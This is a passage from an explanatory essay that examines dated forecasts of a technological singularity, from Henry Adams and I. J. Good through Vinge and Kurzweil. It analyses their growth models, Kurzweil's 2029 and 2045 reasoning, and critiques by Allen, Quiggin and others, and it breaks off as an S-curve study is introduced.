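# Forecasts of a technological singularity and the rhetoric of inevitability

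## What is a technological singularity, and who has put a date on it?

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology changes so fast that nobody can foresee what human life will be like afterwards. In most versions, people build artificial intelligence that exceeds their own, and these machines take over invention. Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point where a formula stops giving a usable value, as 1/x does at x = 0. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, where their equations break down. Writers on technology borrowed the word in the second half of the twentieth century, and several have predicted when the singularity will happen. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it in 2045. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

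### Three ideas under one name

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) cite a tally of nine overlapping theories of the singularity. Understanding the predicted dates requires distinguishing three ideas.

One meaning of "technological singularity" is accelerating change, the claim that each decade brings more technical change than the decade before. This claim does not require thinking machines, and people can at least try to measure the rate of change, as the earliest writer discussed below did using coal.

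In another sense, a singularity is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had run into it first, because those who extrapolated technology carefully kept arriving at a future they could not imagine. This definition concerns human knowledge, and the speed of technological progress matters only because it brings the horizon closer.

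An intelligence explosion is the runaway improvement that follows if machines can design better machines than people can. Some authors treat it as the whole subject. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Vinge also held that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

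Each of these ideas can be true without the others. A quantity that doubles every two years is accelerating but easy to predict, which is why Kurzweil can use such trends to pick a year. A machine might improve its successors for a few rounds and then stall because each improvement was harder than the last. A single superhuman machine might make the future unpredictable without a long acceleration first. So a chart of falling computer prices is good evidence that computing is accelerating, but weak evidence that machines will soon redesign themselves.

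### Which kinds of growth reach infinity

Whether a growth curve can give a date for a singularity depends on its formula. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the formula reaches infinity on a finite date. Logistic growth, often called an S-curve, starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. In the table below, all three quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after twenty years.

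| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 2.83 | 4 | 2.61 |
| 35 | 3.36 | 8 | 2.91 |
| 39 | 3.86 | 40 | 3.14 |
| 40 | 4 | infinite | 3.20 |
| 100 | 32 | no meaningful value | 4.86 |

After t years, the exponential quantity is 2^(t/20), the hyperbolic quantity is 40/(40 − t), and the logistic quantity is 5/(1 + 4e^(−0.049t)). The hyperbolic quantity takes 20 years to go from 1 to 2, 10 years to go from 2 to 4, and 5 years to go from 4 to 8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on adds up to 40 years, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times before year 40. The exponential quantity doubles every 20 years and is still finite after a thousand years, at about a million billion.

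An exponential quantity grows at a rate proportional to its size, while the hyperbolic quantity in the table grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, as can happen when something speeds up its own rate of growth. Writers on the singularity often blur the two. Vinge called the coming change "an exponential runaway", and Fisher and Severini describe exponential progress approaching something like a vertical limit, but an exponential curve has no vertical limit. Someone who extrapolates an exponential has to get the date another way, usually by choosing a level, such as the computing power of a brain, and finding when the curve crosses it.

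In the table, the three values are still within a tenth or so of each other at year 10, so a modest measurement error would hide which curve is which.

### From coal to computers

The American historian Henry Adams attempted a dated forecast more than a century ago. Adams (1904), in *A Law of Acceleration*, measured progress by the world's coal output and reckoned that the usable power from it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the Atlantic, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He had no such data for earlier centuries and admitted that "theory may assume what it likes". He concluded that every American who lived into the year 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power". However, doubling every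 ten years would make power in 2000 roughly a thousand times its 1900 level, which is very large but not unlimited.

Five years later, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams (1909) tried a steeper formula. He divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that each lasted the square root of the time of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years gave way to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would then last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four more, bringing thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a hundred years longer, thought would reach that limit in about 2025. Adams expressed his confidence with the words "It may well be!" He also allowed that, instead of an upheaval, thought might simply stop advancing and remain stationary for an indefinitely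 long period.

Adams's arithmetic is unsound because the square root of 300 years depends on the unit. If the same period is counted as 3,600 months, the root is 60 months, or five years instead of seventeen. The rule also gives no end point. Shrinking intervals lead to a finite date only if their sum is finite, but repeated square roots of 300 (17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4 and so on) approach 1, so every phase lasts more than a year and the sum is infinite. Adams reached 1921 only because he stopped at the ethereal phase.

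The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and the theory of computing, about how technology and ways of living kept changing faster. These changes seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam summarized the undated conversation in a single sentence of his own, which gives no year or probability and doesn't mention a superhuman machine. He also wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about events leading up to the Second World War and during it were "amazingly correct", but that after the war von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once.

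The British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine, one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He began from the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he expected it to design even better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion. He judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

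That was one of several dates Good gave. Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original texts of many early AI predictions and found four quite different statements by Good. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 1972 to 1989, if it came within a century at all, which he thought "odds on". In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the explosion. In the 1965 paper he allowed until the end of the century, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in "c. 1994 ± 10". Between 1962 and 1970 his expected wait grew from sixteen years to twenty-four.

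Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the mathematical theory of induction, turned the feedback into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote c for the size of the computer-science community, counting machines along with people, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. His two assumptions were:

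dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first equation means that the community grows as fast as money can buy more machines. The second means that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that a community of constant size would double the computing power per dollar every four years, roughly the pace he saw around him. Together the equations give

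dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

and the c² makes the growth hyperbolic. For any positive spending, c reaches infinity in finite time: after about four and a half years if R is 1, eleven years if R is 0.1, and a little over twenty-one if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the date by only about seventeen years.

To estimate a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost 100 billion dollars. He expected that price to fall a thousandfold in forty years, to 100 million dollars, and spending ten million a year from then on makes R equal to 0.1. His equations then reach infinity eleven years later, in 2036. He did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he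 claimed only that a hundredfold growth in those eleven years seemed "very likely". The schedule also depends on a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take from one to fifty years to develop. In an afterthought, he conceded that his hardware cost might be too low by a factor of three to ten, and that his estimate of the machine size needed might be too high by at least as much.

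In a 1983 magazine article, Vinge applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence, comparing the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Fisher and Severini call the article the first published assertion that the singularity was inevitable. They note that Vinge thought the process leading to it could not yet be predicted, but did not think this mattered.

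Vinge became more specific ten years later, in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He listed several routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He based his timing largely on the steady progress of computer hardware. Charles Platt, a fellow writer, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, always placing the event the same distance in the future. Vinge responded by giving calendar years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". He also gave a second date in the abstract, where he wrote that the technological means would exist "within thirty years", that is, by 2023.

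### The dated forecasts side by side

Later forecasters mostly compared computers with brains. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that, if the rate of improvement continued, supercomputers would have the computing power for human-level AI before 2010. Ten years later he put human-level AI itself at 2040. The philosopher Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Kurzweil's dates come from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, told the Mobile World Congress in 2017 that within thirty years a single computer chip would have an IQ of 10,000.

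| Author | Stated | Event predicted | Date and confidence | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1909 | Thought reaches its limit | 1921, or about 2025; "may well be" | Square roots of the lengths of historical phases |
| Good | 1962 | Machines design better machines, and science develops explosively | 1978; "my guess" | Judgement, with a comparison of lizard and infant brains |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By the end of the twentieth century; "more probable than not" | Judgement |
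| Solomonoff | 1985 | Machines with many times the capacity of all computer scientists | About 2036, given a general theory of problem solving; "very likely" | Hyperbolic equations and falling hardware costs |
| Moravec | 1988 | Supercomputers with the power needed for human-level AI | Before 2010, if the trend continues | Hardware trend against an estimate of the brain |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any route | 2005 to 2030; "surprised" otherwise | Largely the hardware trend |
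| Bostrom | 1998 | Superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Hardware trend against estimates of the brain |
| Moravec | 1998 | Human-level AI, then intelligence far beyond it | 2040, then 2050 | Hardware trend against an estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI, then the singularity | 2029, then 2045 | Exponential trends in computing |
| Son | 2017 | One chip with an IQ of 10,000 | Within thirty years, so by 2047 | Continued progress in computer chips |

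The third column lists different events, so an average of the dates has no clear meaning. Moravec's 1988 forecast was about hardware and could come true without anyone building an intelligent machine. Vinge's could be fulfilled by a person with a sufficiently intimate computer link. Solomonoff's required a hundredfold expansion of a scientific community.

### What a checkable forecast needs

An outsider can score a forecast only if it has a defined event, a date or range of dates, a probability, and a test for whether the event happened. Few of the entries above have all four.

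The event is hard to define. Good's ultraintelligent machine must far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, so a machine that falls short in even one does not qualify. In the notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge distinguished a "hard" takeoff from a "soft" one, which would take years and whose exact beginning and end might be debatable.

A date does not help if it is too vague for the forecast to be proved wrong. Muehlhauser quotes, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who said in 1957 that machines would handle the full range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future".

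The most common omission in these forecasts is a probability. Vinge's "surprised" might mean a one-in-five chance of being wrong, or one in fifty. Good gave his 1994 date a margin of ten years either way, but did not say how likely the machine was to arrive within it. Bostrom, in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, wrote that human-level machine intelligence "might well appear" within half a century, which is compatible with its never appearing. A forecast with a stated probability is easy to score. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 60 per cent scores 0.36, and one who gave it 95 per cent scores 0.90, which is much worse. One miss does not discredit the first forecaster, whose judgement can be assessed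 only over many forecasts.

Son forecasts an IQ of 10,000, but no test could confirm it. IQ scales rank people against other people, usually with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, and nobody could write or calibrate an exam to measure it.

Forecasts also change in the retelling. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied saying it, and that the article contained many other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon's much-quoted claim of 1960, that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, comes from a passage that also lists the jobs where people would keep their advantage.

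### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Forecasters and their critics often call the singularity inevitable, and the word covers three different claims.

"Inevitable" can mean *very probable*. Fisher and Severini use the label "weak transformationalism" for the view that radical change through AI is likely but not guaranteed, and they place Bostrom there. On his account, technical progress has to continue and superintelligence has to be feasible. He expects both but regards neither as certain. Evidence can raise or lower the probability of this kind of claim.

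"Inevitable" can mean certain to happen whatever anyone chooses. Adams wrote this way about his law of acceleration, which he said would not relax to suit human convenience and which it was "futile and fatal" to resist. Vinge made the claim conditionally, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because competition would defeat any government's ban. Such a claim needs much more support than a claim of high probability. An event can be 95 per cent likely because people are likely to choose it, in which case they could still choose otherwise. To show that choice makes no difference, a forecaster has to argue that the outcome would be the same under every policy people might adopt.

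Fisher and Severini put Vinge with the "strong" transformationalists, who hold that the change must come. That fits much of what he wrote, but in his 1993 paper he also wrote "Well, maybe it won't happen at all" and described what failure would look like. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, leaving very powerful machines that never woke up. Vinge thought competition made the singularity inevitable, provided it was possible at all.

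"Inevitable" can also mean *merely presented as settled*, so that the only open questions are when the singularity will come and how people should adapt. This is the rhetoric of inevitability, a style of writing. Vinge's subtitle, "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", takes for granted an era that he admits in the paper might never arrive. A forecast in this style could still turn out to be right, but the style may also influence the outcome. Solomonoff pointed out in 1985 that some public predictions about society are "self-conforming", meaning that a forecaster might have several incompatible forecasts available, and whichever one they published would come true because it was published.

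## How does Ray Kurzweil arrive at 2029 and 2045?

Kurzweil gets his dates by estimating the computing power of a human brain from its neurons and extrapolating the price of the same power in a machine from a century of calculators and computers. He defends the extrapolation with what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next.

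### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) presents the law as a feature of evolution in general, with biology and technology as two examples. The methods an evolving process produces become tools for producing better ones. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that run on older chips. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more money, which speeds up its improvement. Kurzweil holds that the better tools alone would give exponential growth, and that the extra money makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially. *The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) states the law more modestly, for "information technologies like computing".

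The 2001 essay applies the law to the overall pace of progress, which Kurzweil thought was doubling every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A steady doubling every ten years gives closer to 15,000, but he also expected the acceleration itself to increase. Nobody can check either figure, because there is no unit for measuring a year of progress.

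The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, takes Kurzweil to mean that progress doubles in fourteen years, then in another seven, and so on, which soon becomes absurd. If the intervals really halved each time, they would add up to 28 years and the growth would be hyperbolic. Growth is less extreme with a fixed doubling time of a decade. The first twenty years' worth of progress then takes about twelve and a half calendar years, the second six and a half, and the third four and a half. These intervals keep shrinking, but their sum grows without limit, so they don't converge on a date.

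The price of computing is much easier to measure. Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed a thousand dollars bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, a constant doubling time gives a straight line, but Kurzweil's line bent upwards because the doubling time was getting shorter. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

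### How exponential growth becomes double exponential

Kurzweil explains the bend with a small model. V is the computing power that a given sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. His two assumptions are:

V = C1·W

W = C2 · ∫ V dt, from time 0 to t

In the first equation, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and in the second, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, so both quantities grow exponentially.

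To get the bend, Kurzweil adds N, the amount that people spend on computation, and supposes that it grows exponentially too. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V. The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), has the same model as a pair of equations:

N = c3·e^(c4·t)

dW/dt = c1·c2·N·W

with the solution

W = W0 · exp[(c1·c2·c3/c4) · e^(c4·t)]

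The solution has one exponential inside another. Knowledge grows at the rate c1·c2·N, where N is spending, so its growth rate doubles whenever spending doubles. This differs from ordinary exponential growth only because N grows, which Kurzweil assumes rather than derives. If spending levelled off, the doubling time for knowledge would stop shrinking.

The 2001 essay contains an algebraic slip. Its final formula is V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), and because the exponents multiply, this is an exponential in t squared. Its growth rate rises linearly, which is slower than Kurzweil intended. The 2005 version has the right form.

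A double exponential grows extremely fast but is finite on every date. Kurzweil considered equations that reach infinity in a finite time, such as dW/dt = W², which resembles the feedback in Solomonoff's model. He rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because he thought a double exponential matched the data. His equations therefore give no date when growth becomes infinite, so he has to date the singularity by picking a level of computing power.

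To find when computers will reach a given level, he uses a formula fitted to the historical machines:

cps for $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The formula gives a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second (cps) for 1900 and about 2.5 billion for 2000. Its constants come from fitting the formula to data on old machines, so the model explains the curve's shape but not its specific values. The implied doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000, eleven months in 2023 and eight months in 2049.

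### From the price of a brain to 2029

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second (cps) per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 cps. The 2005 appendix uses 10^16 cps, which he thought enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Simulating the finer behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10^19 cps.

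According to the fitted formula, a thousand dollars buys 10^16 calculations per second in about 2023 and 10^19 only eight or nine years later. Kurzweil himself notes that an estimate of the brain's computing capacity can be wrong by several orders of magnitude and shift the forecast by relatively few years. He also assumed that machines after 2000 would do the simple calculations of neural networks, which he thought were at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones. He estimated that this assumption shifted the forecast by about six years.

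His published dates also vary by a few years. A timeline in the German trade magazine Computerwoche dates the thousand-dollar machine of 10^16 cps to 2020. The 2001 essay gives 2023, then mentions 2020 for personal computers a few paragraphs later.

A computer as fast as a brain would still need software to be intelligent, so Kurzweil's 2029 forecast depends on progress in both hardware and software. He planned to get the software mainly by reverse-engineering the brain, which meant scanning it, modeling its regions one by one, and copying the principles. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the 2005 book's reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil wrote that the resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year, that databases of brain scans and models were doubling about as fast, and that working models followed closely behind the data.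 He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a computer that would pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. In the test, a judge converses in text with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which.

AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil argues software will develop fast but never measures its progress in years or compares it with hardware. Sharper scans give researchers more data about an organ, but not necessarily a better understanding of it. The hardware curve gives 2023, and the six years Kurzweil adds to reach 2029 come from his judgement about software rather than from the equations.

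Kurzweil has kept the date of 2029 but has described what will happen then in different ways. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* quotes him as expecting an AI to pass "a valid Turing test" that year. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a much stronger prediction, that an AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do". His account of how AI will get there has also changed. In his 2024 book, he credits the recent breakthroughs to new algorithms and large amounts of data. A machine built that way could meet his deadline without anyone having reverse-engineered a brain.

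### Why 2045 counts as a singularity

For 2045 Kurzweil turns from one brain to all of them. Ten billion people at 10^16 cps each make 10^26 cps. He compares this total with the new computing power that the world buys each year, assuming that yearly spending on computation rises to a trillion dollars by 2030. Following AI Impacts, the reasoning runs like this:

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
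| Computing power for $1,000 | 10^17 cps | 10^26 cps |
| Yearly spending | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| New computing power each year | 10^26 cps | 10^35 cps |
| Compared with all human brains | Equal | A billion times as much |

Kurzweil considers a billionfold expansion of intelligence profound enough to count as the singularity. He does not think the expansion in the early 2030s would be, even though each year's new machines would then match the intelligence of all humanity. He supposes that much greater intelligence would speed up invention. In the 2001 essay he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, for whom one year would be like a millennium. Progress would still be finite, but people with unaided brains could no longer follow it. In the 2024 book he calls "singularity" a metaphor for this inability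 to comprehend, and adds that people would enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt.

AI Impacts questions why the threshold should be a billion times human brainpower. A multiple that large might mark the latest point by which something disruptive must have happened, but Kurzweil gives no reason why the events of the early 2030s would fall short. With his formula and spending of a trillion dollars a year, the threshold would be reached in 2034 if it were a thousand times human brainpower, 2042 if a million times, and 2049 if a billion times. The book's appendix also gives 2049, four years later than the date in its main argument.

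AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil counts the machines built in a year, although his calculation needs the number in use. This makes little difference if hardware lasts only a few years.

Kurzweil has changed his description of the singularity since 2005, but he still expects it around 2045. In his 2024 book, he describes it as people merging with AI by connecting their brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, which would give them millions of times the computing power of their biological brains.

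### If the doubling time stops shrinking

By Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain (10^16 calculations per second, or cps) in 2023 and of all human brains (10^26 cps) in 2049. That ten-billionfold increase takes a little over 33 doublings, averaging just over nine months each. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he claimed that computing per dollar had risen a billionfold since his student days and would do so again in 25 years, which implies a similar rate of about thirty doublings at ten months each.

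Kurzweil's later figures show slower growth than his formula implies. In his 2024 book he reports that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. That is thirteen and a half doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months. The formula gives a gain of about 220,000 times over the same period. Kurzweil stressed in 2001 that his line on the logarithmic chart was not straight, but in 2024 he describes the trend since 1939 as a roughly straight line, which means a constant doubling time.

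If the computing power a dollar buys doubled at a fixed interval of sixteen months, 33 doublings would take 44 years. Starting from 2023, a thousand dollars would buy the computing power of all human brains in 2067, eighteen years later than under the formula. In a *Spectator* review of the 2024 book, Honigmann writes that a dollar bought 12 million computations per second in 2005 and about 48 billion at the time of the review. That 4,000-fold gain means a doubling every eighteen months, which would move the date to 2073.

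Both calculations also take Kurzweil's starting point as given. At 48 billion computations per second per dollar, a thousand dollars buys about 5 × 10^13 computations per second, or about one two-hundredth of a brain's capacity, though the computer and brain figures may not measure the same kind of calculation. If computations per dollar double every sixteen months, closing that gap would take another ten years.

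The forecast therefore depends more on Kurzweil's assumed doubling time than on his estimate for the brain. A thousandfold error about the brain would delay the date by less than nine years on his own curve, while replacing his shrinking doubling time with the one he has since reported would delay it by eighteen.

### The countdown chart

Kurzweil also argues from a much longer history. In the 2005 book, a chart he calls a countdown to the singularity runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as one continuous acceleration, begun by biological evolution and continued by technology.

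The line depends heavily on which events someone puts on the list. Suppose a historian's only rule is to pick one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago. The gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which make a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Someone who followed the same rule in the year 1500 would also have drawn a straight line, with progress apparently speeding up towards 1500.

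The chart's axes make the acceleration look stronger in two ways. First, the next milestone must fall between the last one and the present, so an event twenty years old cannot have a gap of more than twenty years after it. Recent events therefore have short gaps whatever the true pace of change. Second, logarithmic scales make disagreements about the length of a gap look small. On a chart that covers about nine powers of ten, doubling a gap moves its point by less than a third of one power. Evenly spaced events would still give a flat line on these axes. The slope appears when the list gets denser towards the present, as lists tend to when their makers remember recent inventions individually and lump ancient ones together.

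Kurzweil responds to the charge that he chose events to fit his trend by saying that he did not rely on his own list. He combined fifteen lists, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend with more scatter. This rules out a single author's whim as the explanation, but not a bias shared by all the authors, who looked back from about the same point in history.

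The 2045 date cannot come from the chart. If the gap between one milestone and the next is a fixed fraction of the time from the milestone to the present, the milestones converge on the present, so a chart drawn in 2005 would put the singularity in 2005.

The physicist Theodore Modis did much of the work behind the combined version, grouping the entries from the different lists into 28 clusters that he called canonical milestones. In a 2002 paper, however, he fitted exponential and logistic curves to such data, preferred the logistic, and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked and would decline. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he criticised Kurzweil for treating the early part of an S-curve as growth that would keep accelerating. Modis's own forecast has the same weakness as the chart, though, because he fitted his curve to milestones that people had chosen in the same way.

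### Do new S-curves always follow old ones?

Kurzweil agrees that any single technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that a chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential. In 2001 he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end no later than 2019, when the parts would be only a few atoms wide. But he counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology to carry the trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each time one technology reached its limits, another took over, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

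Kurzweil also accepts an ultimate ceiling, and in the *Epilogue* (2005) to his book he puts the capacity of the whole universe at about 10^90 calculations per second. In the comments under John Quiggin's *Singularity draft review* (2005), Tyler Emerson cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could in principle reach about 10^50 calculations per second. Emerson argued that anyone who expected a hundred-year trend to slow down needed extraordinary evidence. A commenter writing as abb1 replied that plenty of things go on for hundreds of years and then stop.

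Emerson is right that known physics leaves ample room for Kurzweil's 10^26, but we can't tell from a distant physical limit when engineers will run out of affordable improvements. Kurzweil's dates also depend on each new technology arriving on time. The four successful handovers so far are encouraging, but four is a small sample. A ten-year gap between two S-curves would delay his dates by about ten years, even if the long-run trend later resumed.

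The pattern is harder to find outside computing. In a discussion of *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* on the forum LessWrong, one reader offered transport as a counterexample. The Concorde airliner and the Blackbird spy plane had both gone out of service without faster successors, and the speed record for a crewed aircraft dated from 1976. Others answered that satellites had taken over the Blackbird's job and that cars had become far safer. The first reader granted the point but thought cars had changed much less since the 1950s than in the half-century before. Even steady improvement would count against a law of acceleration. Kurzweil's narrower 2024 wording avoids most of these examples but covers less of what a singularity would have to transform.

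### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the software half of the forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that even if hardware kept improving, human-level software would require a scientific understanding of how the mind works, and that such understanding doesn't grow exponentially. The further scientists go into a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They expected people at the end of the century to still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

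The brake changes Kurzweil's assumption that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, and so to existing knowledge. If discoveries get harder, the rate might instead be proportional to the square root of existing knowledge. With constant spending, knowledge would then rise with the square of time, which is far slower than any exponential. With exponentially rising spending, knowledge would grow exponentially, but its percentage growth rate would no longer keep increasing.

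Kurzweil replied in the same magazine within days, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves feared because it has to fit into the genome. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain. He concluded that the trillions of connections in an adult brain must come from a much simpler plan, which repeats the same patterns many times. He also argued that software was improving, citing a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in that 43-million-fold gain, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

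The planning problem is good evidence that algorithms can improve faster than hardware. But that problem was well defined, and the dispute is about one that nobody yet knew how to define.

One objection to the genome argument in the LessWrong discussion was that Kurzweil's count leaves out the complexity of the cells, chemistry and growing body that "read" DNA. A short code is enough only if the decoder can already interpret it. One commenter noted that anyone can encode all of Wikipedia in a single bit if the decoder already contains Wikipedia. The genome does limit how much *design* information evolution stored, but a programmer would also have to reproduce enough of the machinery that turns the design into a brain, or find a way to do without it.

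According to AI Impacts, a main disagreement between Kurzweil and critics such as Allen is how fast neuroscientists gain relevant understanding, and settling it would take better measures of progress in neuroscience. This disagreement matters less if engineers can build capable AI without first understanding the brain, but then Kurzweil's brain-scanning trends no longer support his date either.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

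Quiggin, an Australian economist, found most of Kurzweil's 2005 book unconvincing but took the falling price of computing seriously. He described two possible results of a thousandfold improvement over twenty years. People might do mostly the same things as before, very fast and at almost no cost, in which case computing would add less and less to economic growth. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, as it had taken over photography and music, so that a growing part of the economy improved at the pace of computing. His example was communications, where productivity growth jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent around 1990.

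The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, the elasticity is above one, so their spending rises by half and computing takes a larger share of the economy. If they buy only one and a half times as much, the elasticity is below one, so their spending falls by a quarter and the share shrinks. Growth continues at its familiar rate of about 3 per cent only if the elasticity stays very close to one, a condition Quiggin called a knife-edge.

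Quiggin suggested one reason why it might stay there. In problems such as weather forecasting, each equal step forward can require several times more computation than the last. If every extra day of useful forecast took ten times the computing power, a thousandfold improvement would add only three days. Exponential progress in hardware would then produce only steady progress in results. Quiggin's draft called such problems "polynomial", but he accepted readers' correction that the difficult ones are exponential. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was a little above one. He concluded that the singularity was best considered science fiction but did not rule out a burst of unprecedented growth.

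Quiggin (2026) reissued the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a new introduction noting that Kurzweil's book had anticipated nearly all the claims now in circulation. The subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. His elasticity argument doesn't produce a date, though, and it allows for an economic explosion as well as a fizzle. Quiggin (2026) was more careful a month later in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, which applied the argument to the companies spending heavily on data centres. If superintelligent agents arrive, AI could grow until it takes over the economy. If AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves most other work unchanged, investors will lose most of that money. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible" but added that nobody could tell for sure.

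Kurzweil assumes that N, the spending on computation in his model, will keep growing exponentially as computing gets cheaper. On Quiggin's analysis, that spending can grow faster than the economy only while the elasticity stays above one.

### Fitting S-curves to the history of AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, tried to settle the question of ceilings with data. They modelled the development of AI as a sum of S-curves:

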